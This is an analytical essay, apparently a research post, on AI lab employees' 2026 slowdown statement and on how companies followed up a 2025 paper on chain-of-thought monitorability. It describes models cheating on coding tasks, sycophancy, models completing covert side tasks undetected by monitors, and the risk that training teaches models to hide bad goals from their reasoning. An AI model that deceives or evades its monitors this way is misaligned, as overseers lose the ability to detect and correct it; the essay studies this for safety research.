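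Meta's chief scientist and two other senior research leaders signed the statement, which could have misled an outsider who assumed strict review into expecting the company to approve. Meta declined to comment to CNN, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected in the Wall Street Journal to keeping superintelligence in the hands of "a few institutions", which Semafor reported as disagreement with the petition. He also rejected the idea that a small group of experts should decide what is best for society, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*.

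In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay along similar lines. In *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner (2026) present it as a challenge to the vision of OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg found it "inherently problematic" to claim that people can be safe from AI only if very few of them control it.

Someone could accept both Zuckerberg's argument and the petition. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed it while warning that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI into too few hands. But nobody would have guessed from the names of Meta's signatories alone what its chief executive was about to publish. Most likely, Meta either didn't review the signatures or let people sign regardless of its own view. Either way, readers can learn almost nothing about the company from the signatures, as in the first row of the example.

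Google's position is harder to determine. CNN reported only that the company did not immediately respond, which may mean only that its press office missed a deadline. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. That is close to the request, though a body that tests models may have no power to slow their development. His proposal is better evidence of what DeepMind's leadership wanted than the signatures of 191 people across Google.

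### The dispute over cautious wording

Mowshowitz called the statement "masterfully worded" and argued that it was as explicit as it could be without losing too many important signatures. The drafters asked for preparation instead of immediate action, chose "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the possibility that AI could kill everyone. People who disagreed about how great the danger was, or when to act, could therefore all sign. Mowshowitz would have gone further, but he thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right.

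Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, went through the statement clause by clause and judged it decent by the standards of 2024. Its first sentence says that AI could create a much better future, but "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a feeble way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilisation.

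He had a subtler objection to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected the public would take it to mean incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, while signatories could take it to mean machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would be much use against a self-improving AI. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but thought "stop" would have driven many signatories away.

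Soares is right about what the public can learn from the text, and Mowshowitz is probably right about what it took to collect the names. Cautious wording attracts more signatures, but it also makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer's company would support. Suppose an outsider again starts with a 30% chance, this time that a company would support an actual slowdown. A company that would support one might let its staff sign this milder request 90% of the time, and a company that wouldn't might do so 70% of the time. A signature would then raise the outsider's estimate only to 36%.

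Soares assumed that every company's communications team had fought over the wording, which Altman's remark makes plausible for OpenAI. The drafters also had to consider the US government. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found the language "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that this might reflect an unsettled regulatory environment. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and US officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Soares saw a phrase about building on existing work to monitor new models as the industry's attempt to protect itself, while Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House. Some of the caution may also have been sincere. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't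 want a pause.

### From the statement to the companies' own proposals

Three weeks after the statement came out, no company had formally agreed to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing. Hassabis's standards body and a White House plan to vet models before wide release were still proposals.

OpenAI's language changed in September. On the 12th, Altman said the company would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that American companies could coordinate. Two days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought shifting the focus to safety would have downsides but be worth it. By the 15th, he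 was saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing was not the same as stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*).

A more concrete proposal followed on 30 November. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

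Pachocki suggested measuring models by their perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text. A perplexity of ten means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. A limit could be a score that no company's model may beat until the company has shown that its safeguards are good enough.

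Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Such training can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so the limit might not reflect the improvement.

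Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the title of Kaplan's reply repeats that phrase. Four months after they jointly asked for tools to pace AI, they disagreed about the first specific tool. The statement leaves open what the tools should measure, so they hadn't contradicted themselves, but outsiders couldn't have predicted the disagreement from their signatures.

The dates are consistent with companies gradually carrying out their employees' request, but also with other causes. OpenAI had paused some model training after the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman said was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". On 3 September the sponsors of several state AI laws called such incidents "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic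 with a public warning a few days later. Any of these could have led the companies to act without the employees' statement, and Anthropic had taken its position before it. The employees' statement also asked for government action, so a voluntary agreement between companies is closer to what Schulman wanted in his comment than to what everybody signed.

Better evidence of an effect would be an internal document in which executives cited the signatures as a reason to change course, or a company that changed course soon after its staff signed while a similar company without signatories did not. The statement may still have made later proposals easier. After July, every company knew that senior people at its rivals were willing to discuss a slowdown in public. Schulman said he had signed to create this kind of shared knowledge.

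### Researchers' influence on their employers

So far the company has decided what its researchers may sign, but the researchers may also be changing what the company wants. Curi reported in October 2026 that a small group of elite researchers had unusual influence over company policy because they were so hard to replace. An investor in OpenAI told her that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

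In one of Curi's examples, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. In another, researchers and other employees at OpenAI said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. In a third, researchers at Anthropic complicated an attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

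An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company had "a lot of debate" internally and welcomed it, but that its policy depended on what it was seeing in its own technology and on how fast capabilities were advancing. Curi's article contains no reply from Anthropic. People close to the companies gave her a third explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make it as favourable as possible.

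Everyone involved has a reason to tell the story as they do. Employees may like to think that they changed their company's mind, and a company wouldn't want legislators to believe that its staff can overrule it. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The cancelled donation is probably the best evidence that employees had influence, because new findings about a model's abilities don't obviously explain a decision about political spending, though public hostility to AI might. The bills are weaker evidence, since OpenAI's own security incidents gave it a reason to support audits whatever its researchers thought.

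The signatories' influence also has limits. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October had all signed "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had itself endorsed the statement, so they were probably not dismissed for signing it.

If researchers have this much bargaining power, their signatures are a poorer guide to what the company currently thinks. A company that needs to keep its best scientists will let them sign things it dislikes. If it lets them sign 70% of the time when it doesn't favour a recommendation, instead of 40%, a signature raises the chance that it favours the recommendation from 30% to only 33%. But those scientists may later persuade the company, so their signatures could be a better guide to its policy in a year's time.

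## What the companies did after the chain-of-thought paper

If senior researchers can influence their employers over time, the July 2025 paper on chain of thought should have had some visible effect by now. The paper recommended that developers create evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and use them when deciding what to train and release. The table shows how far four of the authors' employers had followed these recommendations by early December 2026.

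| Company | Developing evaluations | Publishing results | Using them in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Built 13 and released most of the data | Updated older system cards and made a conditional promise for future ones | Said it planned to; critics question its choice of architecture for one model |
| Anthropic | Runs several related tests | Reported related results in its September 2026 system card | Uses them in assessing risk; effect on releases not established |
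| Google DeepMind | Published a test in October 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" doesn't mean that a company did nothing.

### Measuring monitorability and publishing the results

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) gave the fullest answer to the first recommendation, introducing a suite of 13 evaluations. In some, the testers change one thing about a task, such as adding a hint, and a monitor has to work out from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. In others, experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something the testers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

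In its basic form, the score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless ones it does not flag. A monitor that gets nine out of ten right in each group scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable". Reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitorability scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For comparison, OpenAI used other companies' models that expose their full reasoning, including an older one from Anthropic. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore makes it harder for others to run these tests, a drawback not mentioned in the July paper.

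The second recommendation took longer to carry out. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that other developers could start reporting too. They also added results to the existing system cards of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. They wrote that OpenAI would report results for future leading reasoning models as long as monitorability "remains an important layer in our AGI safety strategy".

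The July paper's escape clause put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas OpenAI can end its promise by changing its strategy. It had not done so by November, when it still called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. By then, as Davies and Bearman noted, it had also reported a substantial drop in one model's monitorability, so it was publishing unfavorable results too. This doesn't show that every later system card contains the full suite.

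Guan and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the method, which bears on the joint paper's condition that evaluations be "credible". For the tests that change one thing about a task, OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, then discards problems on which the change had no effect. But if a change does nothing, chance alone will make it look effective about half the time. Under the old method, these false cases made one model seem to become less monitorable during training. The new method uses 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the other 40% to calculate the score, so the chance results that get a problem chosen don't also affect its score. This removed the unfavourable result but didn't produce a favourable one, because too few valid problems remained to report a score for the later part of that training. Anyone can check the published code. The correction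 came nine months after the joint paper, which supports the authors' view that nobody was ready to name a standard test in 2025.

Anthropic, by contrast, reports whether a model could evade a monitor if it tried, and gives no single monitorability score. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes tests of how well the model controls what it writes in its reasoning and whether it can finish a covert side task undetected. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at both, which the company took as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Anthropic put this finding in the summary at the front, although a reviewer worried about the company's reputation would have wanted it somewhere less prominent.

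Google DeepMind's clearest contribution is the test by Emmons and colleagues. Meta's only author on the July paper, Joshua Saxe, had already helped write an open-source security tool that reads AI agents' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite the tool in the July paper as evidence that monitoring can work, so it can't count as a response to that paper.

### Reasoning that the companies graded by mistake

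The July paper warned about rewarding models for how their reasoning looks, though its recommendations don't forbid it. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep the reasoning out of the grading, but in 2026 both disclosed that they had accidentally included some.

In April, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that assigns rewards in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic thought it plausible that the error had some effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning but didn't know whether the effect was significant.

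Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier mistake of this kind in training Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't made clear to its staff whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood thanked Fabien Roger, one of Anthropic's five authors on the July paper, for feedback on this criticism.

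Redwood argued that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty sample among 100 is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, so a company that wants to rule out small leaks needs software to detect them.

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the grading. OpenAI then built software to scan its past training runs and found that some graders had been reading the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. Letting graders read the reasoning went against what Korbak, Carroll and Baker had called OpenAI's "ongoing commitment".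 Guan and colleagues had described the policy more loosely in April, writing that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong" direct pressure on the reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. Letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its rewards, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

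Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, writing that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still had doubts about rare effects, and saw a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to leave out signs of bad goals that they would otherwise have written down. A steady average score can't rule that out. The risk depends heavily on the total amount of training, because even weak pressure can matter if the company applies it often enough. OpenAI knows the total but withheld it as commercially sensitive.

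OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of the post before publication and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. But the reviewer wrote that a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting would still find the post "absolutely not convincing", because several of its assurances rest on evidence that OpenAI didn't share.

Redwood also warned companies and activists against focusing too much on these accidents. A company could keep its rule and still lose monitorability, because developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, which can pass on habits of reasoning. Rewards for good-looking answers can also affect the reasoning.

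### Training and release decisions

It is hardest to tell whether companies followed the third recommendation, since a company can weigh monitorability carefully and still decide that something else matters more. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it planned to use its evaluations "to inform future modeling and data decisions". They could inform the choice between a larger model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer. OpenAI had found that the smaller model can roughly match the larger one and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. It called this extra computing a "monitorability tax" and thought developers might eventually have to accept it. If a company said when releasing a model that it had accepted the tax, that would be good evidence that it had acted on the recommendation.

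The best-known dispute is about OpenAI's Astra model. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that sends text through some layers more than once. This lets a model do more thinking before it has to write anything down, as Hashim (2026) explained in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said that if the report is true, Astra's design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitorability and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

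Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the July 2025 paper, a fact that Constantin (2026) put in the headline of *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The paper doesn't settle their argument, because it only suggests that developers consider such a choice and document it. Pachocki could say that OpenAI had considered the matter and that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Greenblatt could say that one number in a social media post is a poor explanation. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the post. Depth limits how much a model can work out without writing, but it doesn't measure how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

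On 10 November, OpenAI published more general findings in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which lists Pachocki as an adviser and Korbak as a contributor who did the work before leaving the company. The researchers found that better text prediction and some changes in architecture improve what a model can do without written reasoning. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, though they called their measures imperfect.

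The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests of models before release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. So monitorability was declining even as developers got better at measuring it. This is compatible with all of the July paper's recommendations, which call for companies to weigh monitorability but not to keep it at any particular level.

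### What the companies' industry body recommended

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief on chain of thought is firmer than the July paper on two points, although one might expect a text that several companies issue through a joint body to be weaker than one their employees sign as individuals. The Forum advises against training the reasoning to "look nice" and prefers architectures that need written reasoning. Both positions apply only "all else equal", and the second only until other ways of looking inside a model give similar insight. The Forum also declined to recommend showing reasoning to the public, because doing so could put pressure on developers to tidy it up.

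The July paper describes a developer accepting a small loss of monitorability in return for much better behaviour. The Forum instead describes a developer turning down a slight gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much harder to read, which is the kind of performance sacrifice a company would be expected to resist.

The Forum asked for results in model cards only "as appropriate", and did not ask for the methods and limitations that the July paper had requested. It added that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, and that future research might favour training the reasoning after all.

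Phrases such as "all else equal" probably made the firmer advice easier to approve, since a company can accept a preference if it alone decides when all else is equal. The Forum also had six more months of research to draw on, and its unnamed writers didn't have to find wording that forty-one people would sign. A text's firmness therefore seems to depend less on whether it comes from an institution or from individuals than on the burden it would place on the people who approve it. A preference is less of a burden to a company than a duty to publish its failures.

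### Silence about training, and what a promise should contain

The paper's three recommendations don't include disclosing whether a company trains on the chain of thought, and for a time several leading developers didn't disclose it. In autumn 2025 critics pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had said nothing on the subject, while OpenAI had said it didn't train on the chain of thought. They found Anthropic's silence especially odd because the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise very thorough and had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

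Anthropic responded to the paper in its next system card, for Claude Haiku 4.5. But it left the subject out again in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which one critic hoped was an oversight. The April 2026 risk report was far more specific and listed both Anthropic's general practice and the exceptions to it.

Some critics weren't satisfied either with OpenAI's assurance to METR that there was no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. A company could truthfully say this even if it had used a method that puts pressure on the reasoning for some other purpose and nobody had studied the side effects. The critics wanted companies to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge, or to show the details to an independent body that could publish its conclusions.

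Safety researchers have since debated what a firmer promise should contain. Under one results-based proposal, developers would use a model internally only if a monitor still caught the model when researchers gave it difficult sabotage tasks and helped it do its best. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, so a company could change its models' architecture if it found another way to see what they were doing. This addresses the concern in the July paper that firm promises might block better methods.

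Opponents of that proposal would rather forbid the architectures. By the time anyone can run the tests, the company has paid for the model and wants to use it, so every doubtful result would start an argument that the safety staff would probably lose. Going back to the old architecture would mean repeating a very expensive training run. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to look for, and a new architecture might do its damage gradually over several generations of models. Defenders of the first proposal reply that a design is easier to get withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it.

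The two ideas can be combined. A third would require companies only to disclose their models' results, with an outsider confirming the methods. A promise about architecture is the easiest to check but could become outdated, while a promise about results would last longer but give the company more room to argue. The architecture rule looks stronger for now, if it expires when better inspection methods become available, because the companies with the most to gain from breaking a promise would also run the tests. The Forum's brief already contains a mild version of that arrangement.

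A company that makes such a promise alone may lose business to one that doesn't. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat this as a coordination problem and consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. They think which of these is needed depends on the size of the monitorability tax. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on such commitments before OpenAI dismissed him.

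### Whether the paper changed anything

The people who recommended evaluations in the joint July paper were often already building them. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* described monitoring the chain of thought as possibly "one of few tools" for overseeing superhuman models. Five of the six OpenAI employees who signed the July paper had worked on the research behind that announcement. Four of the five Anthropic signatories had co-written a study, released by May 2025, of what reasoning models leave out of their written reasoning.

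Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Baker also had the authority to continue the work. Both helped write the April 2026 text in which OpenAI promised to report results, and neither needed a joint paper to see that the work was important. The paper may have helped them get staff or persuade colleagues in other departments, but nothing public shows that it did.

Regulation is another possible cause. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in the same month as the paper. As Constantin pointed out, under the code companies file this kind of reporting with the EU's AI Office. A company that expects to give the information to a regulator has less reason to keep it out of a system card.

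The developers differ too much for a good comparison between companies with authors on the paper and companies without. The closest available comparison comes from a list critics made of companies that had said nothing about training on the chain of thought. The list included Google DeepMind, which had eleven authors on the paper, Anthropic, which had five, and xAI, which had none. This is discouraging but weak evidence, since the paper contained no request for that disclosure and only a few months had passed.

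The paper's influence is easiest to see in what other people wrote. The Frontier Model Forum cited it twice and repeated its main recommendations. The paper had also called for standard measurement across the industry, and Guan and colleagues gave this goal as a reason for releasing their tests. OpenAI would probably have built the tests anyway, but it had less reason of its own to share them with its rivals, so the paper is more likely to have influenced the decision to release them.
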